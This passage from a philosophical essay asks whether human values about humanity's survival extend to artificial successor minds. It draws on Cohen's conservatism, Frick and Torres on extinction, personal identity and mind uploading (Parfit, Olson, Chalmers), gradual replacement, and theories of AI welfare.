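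The appeal to kinship suggests that the definition should refer to lineage rather than to "human bodies". Suppose beings with bodies exactly like ours evolved by chance on a distant planet, and they reason, have a culture and flourish. If everyone on Earth died, the existence of these beings would hardly satisfy someone who wanted her own kind to go on. If kinship is what matters, human bodies matter because they usually come with shared ancestry.

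The definitions give these results:

| What "humanity" means | Last Man Standing | Stupid Virus | Hell on Earth | Humans evolve into a new species | The peaceful future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The species *Homo sapiens* | Continues | Continues | Continues | Ends | Ends |
| The lineage | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues | Ends, unless building a mind counts as descent |
| Capacities and achievements | Mostly ends | Ends | Reason continues, flourishing ends | Continues | Continues |
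| A collective that lasts through time | Barely continues | Probably ends, since nobody understands its past | Continues | Continues | Disputed |
| Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing | Ends | Ends | Ends | Depends on whether the new bodies count as human | Ends |
| Earth-originating intelligent life | Continues | Probably ends | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Beings with H | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues | Ends |

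H and the lineage give nearly the same results. They come apart when people gradually turn into something that is no longer an organism.

### Keeping what we have

Even if the wish for humanity to go on refers to a lineage or collective that excludes artificial minds, a successionist can ask why anyone should want to preserve that lineage or collective when something better is available.

The best-known answer comes from the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, a socialist whose conservatism has little to do with party politics. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) argues for a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with more valuable ones. Cohen thinks that someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one treats the first statue as a mere container for beauty. His main idea is particular valuing, which means valuing an existing thing itself,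 and not only the good qualities that a substitute could share. He adds that we can also value something for its special relation to us, and that we should accept some things as given instead of trying to reshape them.

If humanity is like the statue, we have a reason to keep it even though the artificial minds would be better. What we keep has to be the lineage or the collective, because individual humans will die in any case and others could have the same capacities. Nobody destroys anything in the peaceful future, but letting humanity end could still be a failure. According to Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, Cohen's bias sometimes requires us to preserve a thing as well as to refrain from destroying it.

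The bias is not absolute. In Bader's notation, an existing thing *x* has some intrinsic value and also some extra weight Δ(*x*), and we should replace it with *y* only if

*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*).

If humanity is worth 100 and Cohen's conservatism gives it an extra weight of 30 because it already exists, we should refuse successors worth 120 and accept successors worth 140. Cohen admits that his conservatism is "an expensive taste", but he doesn't think we should keep what exists however much better the replacement is. Since the ten billion minds live better than most humans ever have, his argument might even favour replacement if the extra weight is small enough.

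One of Bader's objections is that the bias towards existing valuable things would also protect our replacements. We should deplore the change beforehand, but afterwards the artificial minds exist and are valuable too. If one of them found a store of human DNA and proposed to hand the planet back to us, a follower of Cohen would have a reason to object. This is odd but perhaps not absurd, since people who would have fought the demolition of a Victorian railway station may later campaign to save the concrete one that replaced it.

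Bader's other objection concerns replacement that will happen whatever we do. Cohen's bias favours things that will exist as well as things that exist now. If successors are certain to come, and the bias gives them as much extra weight as it gives us, we have no reason to regret being replaced. Richard Sutton believes that succession to AI is inevitable. If he is right, Cohen's argument gives us no reason to resist it or even to be sad about it. That seems wrong, since people rightly grieve for deaths that nobody could have prevented. Bader suggests that we think of existing things as having a status we must respect, rather than additional value.

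Nebel (2021) agrees with Cohen in *Conservatisms about the Valuable* that we should care about valuable things and not merely about the value in them, but he doesn't think it follows that we should keep them. Someone who treasures a dress because it belonged to Princess Diana might lose it but acquire another of her dresses. It isn't obvious that she has much to regret, even though she never treated the first dress as a mere means. Nebel also points out that we have no reason to make sandcastles last forever. And he thinks we should destroy a convincing forgery of Aristotle's lost book on comedy if that would recover the original, even though only the forgery exists now.

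Nebel discusses two other explanations of why we should keep things. One, from Samuel Scheffler, is that we have reason to preserve something if we value it and it is worth valuing. This suits the reference argument, which also starts from what people value. Scheffler also thinks that valuing something requires acquaintance with it, which helps to explain why people can't value the successors in our place now, since nobody is acquainted with minds that don't yet exist. But replacement in the peaceful future takes several generations, and the last few humans may be fonder of their artificial friends than of humanity. On Scheffler's view, they might then have little reason to mind being replaced.

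People may also be acquainted only with some humans, and not with *humanity*. MacLean quotes David Hume's claim that people have no such passion as "the love of mankind, merely as such". If Hume was right, premise 1 needs rewording, because the values in question would be about our children, our friends and whoever they go on to care about.

Nebel's own explanation is that if a thing is worth caring about for its own sake, we have reason to preserve it when lasting longer would be good *for it*. This is easy to accept for a person, but no person in the peaceful future dies early, so if anything is worse off, it must be humanity itself. Nebel accepts that an ecosystem or a friendship can fare well or badly, and that a friendship goes better if it continues. But he thinks a song or a conversation has a proper end and doesn't benefit from being prolonged. An argument against replacement based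 on his view would have to show that humanity is more like the friendship than the song.

Others keep Cohen's examples but explain them differently. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that someone who wants to maximize value can count a thing's history as one source of its value. For example, humans made the first music, and no successor can do that again. But on this view, that history is weighed against other sources of value, and the successors would have a history of their own. *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* finds Cohen's view insufficient as a general objection to enhancing humans and supplements it with reasonable partiality for humanity. Objections to replacement may also need this partiality, in which case they depend heavily on premise 4.

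### Final value, the sphinx and the forest

Frick gives a more direct reason to want humanity to survive. He thinks that humanity has final value, which is value for its own sake, apart from usefulness. We respond to final value by cherishing and protecting the thing that has it, and this doesn't commit us to wanting more instances of it. We can therefore want humanity to last without wanting the population to be as large as possible. Frick rejects the view that humanity's survival matters only because it would add more happy people, since that view implies it would be no worse for trillions of people to live all at once, followed by extinction, than for the same number to live over millions of years.

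Finneron-Burns asks what the instances are supposed to be. There is only one humanity, so it makes little sense to talk of having more instances of it. The remark works better if it is about individual humans, but then cherishing humans would not commit us to creating more of them, and without more, humanity would end when the present ones died. Frick has told her that he doesn't intend this. She compares the Great Sphinx of Giza, which we can preserve without wanting a second one, with a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace those that die.

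Frick can accept the comparison between humanity and a forest. A person can love a forest and replant it where trees have fallen without wanting to cover the whole country in trees. On this reading, final value belongs to the collective, which always needs new members but no exact number of them. Finneron-Burns asks how many trees make a forest, and how many humans make humanity. We don't need an exact answer for forests, so perhaps we don't need one for humanity either.

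The forest comparison does not settle which replacements preserve the forest. If foresters replace dying oaks with maples, one at a time, most people would say that the same forest is still there, but it does not survive if they put up lampposts instead. In the peaceful future, artificial minds live and work beside humans for several generations, learn from them, and remain after the humans are gone. If humanity is a collective, defenders of premise 2 need to explain why these minds are more like lampposts than maples. Ancestry is a possible explanation, but it relies on lineage rather than on membership in a collective.

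Frick's account of why humanity has final value makes this harder. According to Finneron-Burns, Frick refers to our capacities for complex language and rational thought, our sensitivity to moral reasons, our ability to make and appreciate art, music and science, and our sense of history. The ten billion minds have all of these, so the capacities should give the successors whatever final value they give humanity. Frick does call the capacities unique, but uniqueness is a poor basis for their value, because humanity would then lose some of its worth if any other beings learned to reason.

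His better reply is that the capacities could explain why humanity is worth cherishing, even though what we cherish is humanity and not the capacities. A statue is worth keeping because it is beautiful, but that doesn't make us indifferent between it and another beautiful statue. This reply depends on Cohen's idea of particular valuing. It needs more than final value, because some things that are good for their own sake are perfectly replaceable. Nebel's example is a pleasant sensation, which we would happily exchange for a slightly more pleasant one.

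So Frick's reasons apply equally to an AI that has the capacities, while Cohen's protect such an AI only once it exists. Cohen's reasons then favour keeping both the AI and humans, so they support coexistence and give no reason to get rid of the AI.

### Which views find a loss in a peaceful replacement

Torres classifies views of human extinction by distinguishing the process, Going Extinct, from the state that follows, Being Extinct. Almost everyone agrees that the process is bad if people suffer or die early. On what Torres calls equivalence views, nothing else about extinction is bad, while on further-loss views, the absence of humanity involves additional losses. Pro-extinctionists think Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though most oppose killing anyone to bring it about.

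Torres, who is mostly an equivalence theorist, considers a case close to the peaceful future. A superintelligent AI gives everyone good arguments against having children, and the species fades away over 120 years. An equivalence theorist has no objection to this, provided nobody coerces anyone, and so should have none to the peaceful future either. The only possible objection would be to any distress the last generations felt at knowing they were the last. Torres also quotes earlier work in which Finneron-Burns uses the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism to argue that extinction would not be wrong if it had no involuntary bad effects on the interests of people alive at the time. This makes her conclusion that replacement may be no better than extinction milder than it sounds, because replacement might not wrong anybody if everyone chose it freely.

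Further-loss theorists have less reason to object to the peaceful future than one would expect, because most of the losses on Torres's list don't occur in it. These theorists agree with Derek Parfit that the difference between killing 99% of humanity and killing all of it is far greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%. Some of them care about the well-being that future people would have had, and the artificial minds have plenty of it. Others care about unfinished projects, such as a complete theory of the universe, which the successors could complete. Ord fears a universe without moral agents, but the successors are moral agents, and they continue art and science. To find a loss here, a further-loss theorist has to value this particular humanity, as Cohen's argument would allow, or human ways of doing things. Scheffler values human ways of doing things when he includes family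 celebrations and jokes among the things that would disappear with us, although he would have to decide whether they really disappear if the successors still tell the jokes.

Pro-extinctionists would disagree about replacing humans with artificial successors. The philosopher David Benatar thinks that coming into existence is always a harm because life contains suffering. He might welcome the end of human births, but he would be unlikely to welcome the creation of ten billion new minds that can suffer. An environmentalist who wants humans gone for the sake of other species would need to know how the machines affected the biosphere.

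Successionists are hard to classify because Torres's categories depend on what "humanity" means. If it means *Homo sapiens*, they are pro-extinctionists, and Torres is willing to put some transhumanists in that group for the same reason. If it means Earth-originating intelligent life, they don't want humanity to go extinct, and many would say they are trying to make sure it never does.

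## Mind uploading and gradual change

None of the ten billion minds in the peaceful future used to be human, but suppose one of them did. A dying woman paid a company to scan her brain and run the result on a computer, and two centuries later the resulting mind remembers her childhood, misses her sister and is still trying to finish her novel. If this mind is the woman, her wish to go on living has come true, and that wish, one of the most self-regarding anyone can have, refers to an artificial mind.

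A successionist can build on this case:

- **A.** An upload of me would be me, or would preserve what matters in my survival.
- **B.** An upload is an artificial mind.
- **C.** So even my most self-regarding values reach some artificial minds.
- **D.** Designed AIs are like uploads in the respects that matter here.
- **E.** So these values reach designed AIs too.

If the argument works, premise 2 of the reference argument is false even for the values that seem most likely to exclude machines. Claim B is true by definition. Philosophers have argued mostly about claim A, but the argument also needs claim D. Without it, the argument applies only to uploads and not to the ten billion minds, which engineers designed from scratch.

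### What it takes to survive

*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers 2014) describes several methods of uploading. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the record into a computer that simulates how neurons behave. In gradual uploading, tiny robots attach to individual neurons, learn to do what those neurons do, and replace them. Nondestructive uploading would collect the same information without harming the brain.

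Each method aims to produce a mind exactly like the original, but claim A requires more than likeness. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit points out that two white billiard balls can be exactly alike and still be two balls. If he paints one of them red, it looks different but is still the same ball. Someone who hopes to be alive next year wants one of the people alive then to be her, and a perfect twin would not fulfill that hope. Chalmers says that if he died and a molecule-for-molecule twin lived on, this might be some consolation, but from a self-interested point of view it would be much worse than surviving.

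Animalism holds that each of us is a biological organism and lasts only as long as that organism does. The view fits common sense. Olson notes in *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism* that when you look in a mirror, you see an animal that seems to be exactly your size. An animal can't move into a computer, because a scan copies information and leaves the organism where it was. Olson writes that nobody could point to a computer and say that it was once an embryo of a few dozen cells.

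The main rival view appeals to psychological continuity, which consists of overlapping chains of memory, intention and character. A woman of eighty may remember nothing of being five, but she remembers being forty, and at forty she remembered being five. Sauchelli mentions two kinds of case that favour this view. If surgeons moved your brain into another body and your mind went with it, many people would say you had changed bodies. If machines kept your body alive after it had permanently lost all memory and consciousness, you would seem to be gone even though the organism was still there.

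Even if the psychological view is true, claim A may be false. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, distinguishes two versions of the view. The narrow version requires the same brain to keep supporting the person's mental life, while the wide version allows any causal link between earlier and later mental states. A mind built from a scan could satisfy only the wide version. Weber thinks the narrow version is the best candidate for the standard view.

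Animalists don't have to reject everything artificial. Weber notes that on the usual form of animalism, the brain is not essential to the organism. A woman could then survive the gradual replacement of her whole brain with silicon if the rest of her body stayed alive, though she could not leave that body behind. Her thinking would take place entirely in manufactured parts, so an animalist who accepts this already allows that one of us could have a largely artificial mind.

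### When one person becomes two

Chalmers imagines that technicians upload a man called Dave without harming him, which leaves two conscious beings, the biological BioDave and the uploaded DigiDave. Most of us would say that BioDave is Dave and keeps his house and friends, while DigiDave is a copy. But the technicians could have made DigiDave from the same information if the scan had destroyed Dave's brain. If DigiDave is only a copy when Dave's brain survives, it is hard to see why he would be Dave when the brain is destroyed.

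If DigiDave is Dave only when nobody else has a better claim, then whether Dave survives as DigiDave depends on what happens to somebody else. A stricter rule, that nobody survives being copied, has even stranger results. Olson remarks that Martians might be scanning his brain at this moment and building a mind from the data. Under the stricter rule, he would cease to exist mid-sentence, and a new person with false memories would finish the sentence without anyone noticing.

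Parfit's answer uses a case of fission, in which surgeons separate the two halves of Dave's brain and put each into a new body, and two people wake up who both remember his life. They can't both be Dave, because then they would be the same person, and one can be asleep while the other plays chess. Nothing favours one over the other, so strictly speaking neither is Dave. Yet if only one half had survived the operation, most people would say that Dave had lived, and the success of the other half surely can't be as bad for him as death. Parfit concludes that what matters in survival is the relation Dave has to each of these people, not identity. Chalmers thinks this gives optimists about uploading their best reply, which is that Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave, even if he isn't identical to either.

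This is easier to accept if there is nothing deep about identity. Parfit compares a person to a copse. Someone who knows that several trees are growing together on a hill, and then learns that they are a copse, has learned only what to call them. Similarly, if we know all the facts about physical and psychological continuity between Dave and a later person, and we still ask whether that person is really Dave, we are only asking how to describe those facts. In some cases the question may have no answer.

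Parfit (1987) considered a replica who would take over his life, look after his children and finish his book. On his view, this prospect was about as good as ordinary survival, because the connections of character and memory are what it is rational to care about, though he found this conclusion hard to believe.

Parfit's view supports the second half of claim A, that an upload would preserve what matters, but it also turns the wish to survive into a wish for connections of memory and character to continue. These connections can be stronger or weaker, and one person can have them with several later people at once. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* applies this point to transhumanists, who hope to use technology to free people from their biological limits. They defend uploading by treating a person as a pattern, and the paper argues that they must then explain why anyone should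 want to survive as a posthuman. Suppose the woman's upload improves itself for a thousand years, until it has none of her memories or tastes. It might still be her on the ordinary view of identity, but on Parfit's view she may have little more reason to care about it than about a stranger.

### Olson's objection

Olson argues that transhumanists assume both that a computer could support a conscious person and that *we* could become such people. Olson accepts the first assumption for the sake of argument, but the second doesn't follow from it.

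Suppose the British Wittgenstein Society has a scan of Wittgenstein's brain from shortly before his death. They want to question him about his work but think he has suffered enough, so they decide to question a replica instead. The Austrian society has the same scan and wants to bring back the man himself to attract visitors. Both societies would seemingly have to do exactly the same thing. If so, there is no difference between resurrecting Wittgenstein and creating someone new who is just like him, but Olson thinks there plainly is.

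Olson traces the trouble with uploading to our being material things. A material thing can change all its matter over the years, as our bodies do, but not all at once. It also can't be transmitted as information, which is why nobody can send a shoe by telegraph. Some transhumanists answer that a person is a pattern, which can move from one piece of hardware to another. Olson replies that a pattern can't change. If someone rearranges a square of chairs into a circle, the chairs have a new pattern, but the square pattern has not become a circular one. People do change, for example when they fall asleep, so a person can be at most a thing that *has* a pattern.

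Olson thinks uploading is easiest to defend if people are spread out in time, with earlier and later parts. Two people could then share a body until the day of the scan, as two railway lines can share a track before they diverge. But this defence works only if the later parts have what matters to the earlier ones, and Olson doubts that they do. He imagines that kidnappers are about to scan your brain harmlessly and create an upload. They will then torture either the upload or the human being with your body, and they let you choose which. If uploading preserved what matters, a completely selfish person would be indifferent. Olson would far rather they tortured the upload, and he suspects that most people would agree, though he admits that he may be wrong about what is in his own interest.

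Even if this preference is a mistake, as Parfit could answer, it is still good evidence of what people's values refer to, which is the subject of the reference argument. Parfit himself thinks that science-fiction cases reveal what we believe, not what is true. Anyone who shares Olson's reaction has a wish to survive that doesn't extend to the upload, at least while the original still exists. Others, including people who pay to preserve their brains for scanning, presumably react differently. Claim A may therefore be true of only some people's wishes.

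Walker (2011) suggests a middle position, that an upload preserves a person's type but not the token, as a new copy of a book preserves the novel but not the old volume. He holds that someone might reasonably choose to upload anyway. This might be enough for a woman who mostly wants someone with her mind to finish her novel, but it would not comfort one who values her own life the way G. A. Cohen values an existing statue.

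### How philosophers answered

Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report a survey that they ran in late 2020. They invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 of them (23%) completed it. The question about uploading was an optional extra for most of them, though the survey also assigned it to a random sixth. About a thousand answered:

| Case | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
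| Mind uploading | 27.5% (279) | 54.2% (551) | 18.4% (187) |
| Teletransporter that rebuilds the body from new matter | 35.2% (555) | 40.1% (631) | 24.8% (390) |

These figures count everyone who accepted an answer or leaned towards it. The biological view of personal identity can't account for most of the pessimism about uploading, because only 19.1% of respondents favoured it, while 43.7% favoured a psychological view. Doubts about machine consciousness probably explain some of the pessimism. When asked which kinds of being include conscious members, 39.2% of respondents accepted future AI systems and 26.8% rejected them. A teletransporter produces a living body, so it doesn't raise that doubt, and fewer philosophers thought it would kill the traveller.

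The result is weaker evidence against claim A than it looks. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* describes the case only as "brain replaced by digital emulation", without specifying whether the replacement is sudden or gradual. The question listed only two answers, survival and death, though respondents could also endorse both or write in an alternative. A follower of Parfit, who thinks an upload could have what matters without being the original person, might have chosen any of these, so the figures don't show how many philosophers hold that view.

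### Whether designed AIs are like uploads

Even if claim A is true and the woman's upload is the woman herself, her wish to live on doesn't necessarily extend to an AI that engineers trained on the writing of millions of people.

Such an AI depends on those people, and it may resemble them. It might have learned from the woman's blog, including her account of her father's funeral. But it doesn't remember the funeral, any more than her readers do, and it doesn't intend to finish her novel because she once decided to. No chain of memory and intention connects her to it. Parfit describes a series of operations, each replacing more of his body with cells less like his own. In the last, surgeons destroy him and make a replica of Greta Garbo. On any view, he says, the replica would not be him. The designed AI is at least as far from the woman as that replica is from Parfit.

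A successionist could object that a scan is also only data, and that writing might preserve a person just as well. Chalmers imagines a superintelligent AI that reconstructs Einstein from his writings, recordings, medical data and other people's testimony, and he thinks that someone who accepts ordinary uploading as survival might well accept this too. If he is right, the reason for disqualifying the designed AI is not that it learned from text.

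An upload and an AI differ most importantly in how much of any one person they preserve. Suppose, very crudely, that a mind consists of a million memories, habits and plans. A good upload of the woman would have nearly all of hers. An AI of the same size that drew equally on a million authors would have one item from each. Sauchelli notes that on some psychological theories, a person survives only if a certain proportion of the usual day-to-day connections hold. One in a million would fall short of any sensible threshold, so nobody would survive in the AI, even though it draws on a million people. The AI would share much more than one item with her, such as speaking English, but it would have had those things even if she had never been born.

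Perhaps the AI continues humanity as a whole without continuing any particular person. That might matter to someone who thinks of humanity as a collective with a shared memory. It doesn't support claim D, though, because claim C was about my own survival, and a group I belong to can survive even if I don't.

Uploads undermine one common reason for excluding designed AIs. If the woman's upload is the woman, being made of silicon isn't enough to exclude a mind from what human values refer to. Even a completely alien design might not be enough. Chalmers thinks a person could survive having her whole cognitive architecture rebuilt one component at a time, if each stage were psychologically continuous with the one before. The woman might then become indistinguishable from one of the ten billion minds, although only she had once been a girl with a sister. This is no stranger than Olson's example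 of the Rosetta Stone and a perfect replica. But this means similarity between uploads and designed AIs can't establish claim D, however close it is, because the relevant difference is in their history.

A successionist might still hope to show that designed AIs are "some of us" in a looser sense. Sauchelli works out what this would take on different views of what we are:

| What we are | What our kind of mind needs | Whether an AI could be one of us |
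|---|---|---|
| Biological organisms | Not decisive | Not if it is non-biological |
| Minds | A biological basis, such as living nervous tissue | Only if it is conscious and has the right biological basis |
| Minds | The right organisation, in any material | Yes, if it has the consciousness and continuing mental life that matter to our existence |

The last row is the most favourable to AI. If it is correct, some of us would survive a pandemic that killed every member of *Homo sapiens* but left such AIs alive. Yet an alien with the right sort of mind would also meet these conditions. Sauchelli points out that, on the same view, an event that broke everyone's chains of memory could threaten our existence even if it left every body healthy. The designed AIs' unbroken chains of memory lead back to their own beginnings, not to any of ours.

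### One per cent a month

There may be another way from people to artificial minds, which goes by steps too small for anyone to object to. Suppose that every month surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with silicon circuits that do exactly what the old tissue did. Half of his brain is original after fifty months, and none of it after a hundred, which is a little over eight years. Write Dave(*n*) for the man after *n* months. Chalmers's argument is then:

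1. For every *n* from 0 to 99, Dave(*n* + 1) is the same person as Dave(*n*).
2. If *a* is the same person as *b*, and *b* is the same person as *c*, then *a* is the same person as *c*.
3. So Dave(100) is the same person as Dave(0).

Anyone who rejects the first step has to say that the surgeons kill Dave in some particular month, even though he notices nothing. This is even harder to believe if the surgeons replace less at a time, because eventually replacing a single neuron would have to kill him. Chalmers uses similar reasoning to argue that Dave would stay conscious. Otherwise Dave's consciousness would either vanish with one tiny replacement or fade away while he sincerely insisted that nothing had changed.

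Another view is that survival comes in degrees. If Dave survived each month's step only to degree 0.99, and the losses multiplied, he would survive the whole process to degree 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Chalmers finds it hard to see why we should think Dave is slowly dying, since his mental life carries on as before and ordinary metabolism also replaces the matter in our brains. I think he is right about this case. The multiplication is more worrying if each step also changes Dave's memories and character a little, because the psychological view says these are what matter.

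Chalmers then speeds the process up, from years to hours to seconds, and asks why replacing the whole brain at once should be different. Weber answers that a new part needs time to become part of the working whole. In his simplified model, an object has 100 parts and a new part takes three units of time to become established. If one part is replaced per unit of time, 97 of the 100 parts that help produce the object's next state are established. At five replacements the number falls to 85, at ten it falls to 70, and if all the parts change at once it is zero. A person might therefore survive slow replacement but not uploading by a scan. Weber accepts that the boundary between the two is blurred, as it is for ships and trees.

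Because there is no sharp line, someone who denies that Dave(100) is Dave must explain when Dave stopped existing, or how he could have stopped gradually. But small steps can still add up to a large difference. Dave's brain was biological at the start and is not biological at the end, although no single month made the difference. If replacing 1% could never change whether a brain is biological, the final silicon brain would be biological. The same reasoning in reverse would imply that Dave never had a biological brain. The argument about Dave is better than these because being the same person is transitive, whereas "about as human as" and "close enough to my kind for me to care" are not.

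### From one brain to a species

Suppose that parents alter their children over a hundred generations, or roughly 2,500 years, with each generation moving 1% of the way from us to beings with no biological parts. Every child is recognisably like her parents, and no mother can say that she is human and her daughter is not.

Nobody lives through the whole change as Dave does, so the argument has to rest on descent rather than identity. Descent carries over from step to step, since my daughter's daughter is my descendant however much she differs from me. A person who wants her line to go on can therefore get what she wants from the whole series, provided that a partly manufactured child still counts as a descendant. Someone who wants *Homo sapiens* to go on does not, even though she couldn't say which generation was the first outside the species. Someone who wants there to be people like herself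 gets a little less of what she wants with each generation.

The peaceful future is also gradual, but only in the makeup of its population. Suppose a population of ten billion loses 100 million humans a year to old age and gains 100 million designed minds. After fifty years it is half human and half artificial, and after a hundred years the humans are gone. The population changes by 1% each year, just as Dave's brain changes by 1% each month, but every individual in it is either an ordinary human or a designed mind. The small steps could support the claim that one *society* lasts, especially if the newcomers have time to settle in, as Weber's new parts do. They don't support the claim that any of the newcomers is a slightly altered human.

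Nina Panickssery opposes replacing humans because she prefers her own kind, but she has no objection to very slow improvement if each generation grows out of the last and endorses what comes next, and if nobody is being replaced at any particular moment. Some readers told her that she should therefore accept a much faster simulation of the same process, in which uploads of her and her family evolve for ages on computers and their descendants then repopulate the world. She replied that this would perhaps be fine if there were definitely no bugs and the uploads were faithful and lived lives as real as ours. The simulation would also have to include every intermediate life in full, because she values her children for themselves and not for the grandchildren they might produce. She is less sure about editing herself, gene by gene, into her own distant descendant, but thinks she might agree if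 she could seriously reflect on each step and endorse it.

She doesn't expect anyone to build AI this way, and she thinks the risk of getting it wrong is too high when evolution is already a process that works. But her concessions show that she doesn't object to silicon as such, or even to descendants very unlike us.

Panickssery's requirement that people endorse each step is weaker protection than it may seem. Each step slightly changes the people who approve the next one, so every generation could approve of its successor even if the first would have been horrified by the last. A successionist could add that the last humans in the peaceful future might wholeheartedly endorse their artificial successors. Panickssery's other condition is harder for the peaceful future to meet. She wants a series of beings, each worth caring about for its own sake, that leads from her family to whoever comes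 at the end. A company could meet this condition by faithfully uploading a family and letting them and their children change as they chose, and she might then have to welcome the result, however strange. But the ten billion minds began as untrained software, and no intermediate beings ever linked them to us.

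## Human flourishing and the case for replacing humans

Even if no chain of intermediate beings leads from us to the ten billion minds, a successionist can say that they fulfil the wish for human flourishing. "Human flourishing" can mean that humans flourish, or that someone flourishes in the way humans do, with friendship, love, discovery and music. "Italian cooking" is ambiguous in the same way, since it can mean cooking by Italians or cooking in the Italian style, which a chef in Osaka may do very well. Replacing humans may fulfil the wish for human flourishing in the second sense, but not in the first.

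Most people ordinarily mean the first, since they wouldn't think that happy aliens on a distant planet add to human flourishing. But some might decide on reflection that they had always cared about the friendship and the music themselves, and for them premise 2 depends on whether an artificial mind can have such things.

### What an artificial mind would need

Philosophers usually divide theories of welfare, meaning how well a life goes for the one who lives it, into three groups. Hedonists think a life goes well if it contains much pleasure and little pain. Desire theorists think it goes well if the person gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as knowledge, achievement and friendship, make a life better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. None of these theories refers to humans. They require only a certain kind of mental life, so an artificial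 mind that had it could flourish.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, apply the theories to language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with a store of memories and a way of making plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that researchers built in 2023. Each agent keeps a file of sentences recording its observations and goals. One had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, so it invited every resident, asked what they would like to do, and worked their answers into its plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that on most theories of desire this agent really wants something, so desire theories imply that its life can go better or worse. For objective goods, they point to Voyager, a program that plays the video game Minecraft and adds each skill it acquires to a library.

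They claim only that there is a significant probability that some existing systems have welfare. *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* replies that the leading versions of all three theories don't imply this. Which side is right matters a great deal for how we should treat current AI systems, but less for replacement, because the successors people imagine would have far richer mental lives than the party planner.

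### Whether welfare requires consciousness

The ten billion minds are conscious by stipulation, but people who build real successors can't take it for granted that theirs are. If pleasure and pain are essentially conscious, as most people assume, then hedonism implies that a mind that feels nothing has no welfare. Desire theories and objective-list theories don't obviously imply this, because a person can want a holiday in the Seychelles for years while seldom thinking about it, and can know things while asleep.

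Many philosophers still make consciousness a condition for welfare, partly because unlikely entities, such as corporations, might otherwise count as having it. Mogensen (2024) notes in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness* that "We do not feel sympathy for Samsung," even though there are good arguments that corporations literally want things.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue against the view that welfare requires consciousness. They imagine a being that behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences, and then give it just one, an unchanging white visual field. If its achievements didn't benefit it before, adding the white field would hardly make them do so. They also point out that a person's life can improve while she sleeps if something she wants happens. One could answer that welfare requires only the *capacity* for consciousness, which a sleeper keeps. But then a being that never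 had an experience could have welfare, as long as it was capable of having one.

The white field example shows that irrelevant conscious experience isn't enough, but consciousness may still be necessary because experience may have to be part of the good itself. People who count friendship as a good probably don't mean a friendship in which neither friend feels anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a proposal of this kind, which counts only special, conscious forms of knowledge and desire, and call it ad hoc. In *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, Veit replies that sentience should remain a requirement.

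Mogensen takes a position in between. Someone who leaves the last slice of pizza out of politeness does what he has decided to do, but still gives something up. So the desires that count towards welfare must involve finding a prospect attractive, and Mogensen thinks this takes a positive emotion or something like one. He argues that emotions could occur without consciousness, so an unconscious being could have welfare, though far fewer beings would qualify than if having any goal were enough. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* raises the opposite possibility, that these desires are essentially connected to experience, which could rule out welfare for unconscious AI. On either view, a sentence in a file saying that an agent wants to hold a party is not enough to give the agent welfare.

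### Flourishing as a member of a kind

The philosophers Philippa Foot and Michael Thompson think we can judge how well a living thing is doing only by reference to its form of life. There is something wrong with a wolf that won't hunt with its pack, but not with a tiger that hunts alone. If flourishing always means living well as a member of some kind, the two readings of "human flourishing" mean nearly the same thing. The flourishing humans enjoy would include growing up, depending on others and growing old, and only beings with a human form of life could have it. Artificial minds might flourish in their own way, as oaks do, but that would not be human flourishing.

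It is not clear what their own way would be. A wolf's form of life doesn't depend on what anyone wanted wolves for, whereas engineers choose what an artificial mind is like. Theunissen (2023), in *Explaining the Value of Human Beings*, draws on Foot and holds that things can be good *for* living beings in the primary sense, but for artifacts only in an extended sense, as an oil change is good for a car. But Theunissen also thinks humans have value because we have ends that give point to what we do, and can therefore lead lives that are good for us. The ten billion minds have such ends too, so it would be odd to class them with artifacts such as cars.

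Tying flourishing to kinds also casts doubt on the claim that successors would live better than we do. Bostrom's *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008) considers an objection based on plants. A thriving clover does as well as a thriving rhododendron, and turning the clover into a rhododendron would not benefit it. The same may be true of humans and beings with far greater abilities. Bostrom replies that a plant's interests depend at most on its function, while a person's interests depend partly on what she is interested in, and she may be interested in understanding more physics than any human brain can hold.

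Bostrom's reply seems right about people. We also easily compare the lives of different kinds of beings, since hardly anyone would think a thriving oyster is as well off as a thriving human. Foot's approach may therefore give a reason to deny that artificial flourishing is human flourishing, but it gives little reason to deny that artificial flourishing could be better than human flourishing.

### Posthuman goods

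The philosopher Nicholas Agar makes a narrower claim about what humans have reason to value. He accepts moderate enhancement but opposes radical enhancement, which would raise our abilities far beyond what is now possible for humans. *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford, 2021) reports that his benchmarks for what is possible include Einstein's intellect and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122. Agar calls his position species-relativism, the view that members of one species can properly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, he gives the example of Jane Austen's fiction, which we care about because of what we learn from it about human beings. A vastly more intelligent reader might get as little from *Emma* as we get from a nursery rhyme.

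*The Species-Relativist Argument* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2011) reconstructs Agar's argument against radical enhancement as follows. Humans should pursue what promotes or honours their values. Radical enhancement may create beings of another species, whose ways of living may lack value for humans. So humans should not pursue it. Because this outcome is only possible, Agar also needs a precautionary principle, on which even a small chance of a very bad outcome can be reason enough to hold back. The post questions whether the boundary between species matters that much morally.

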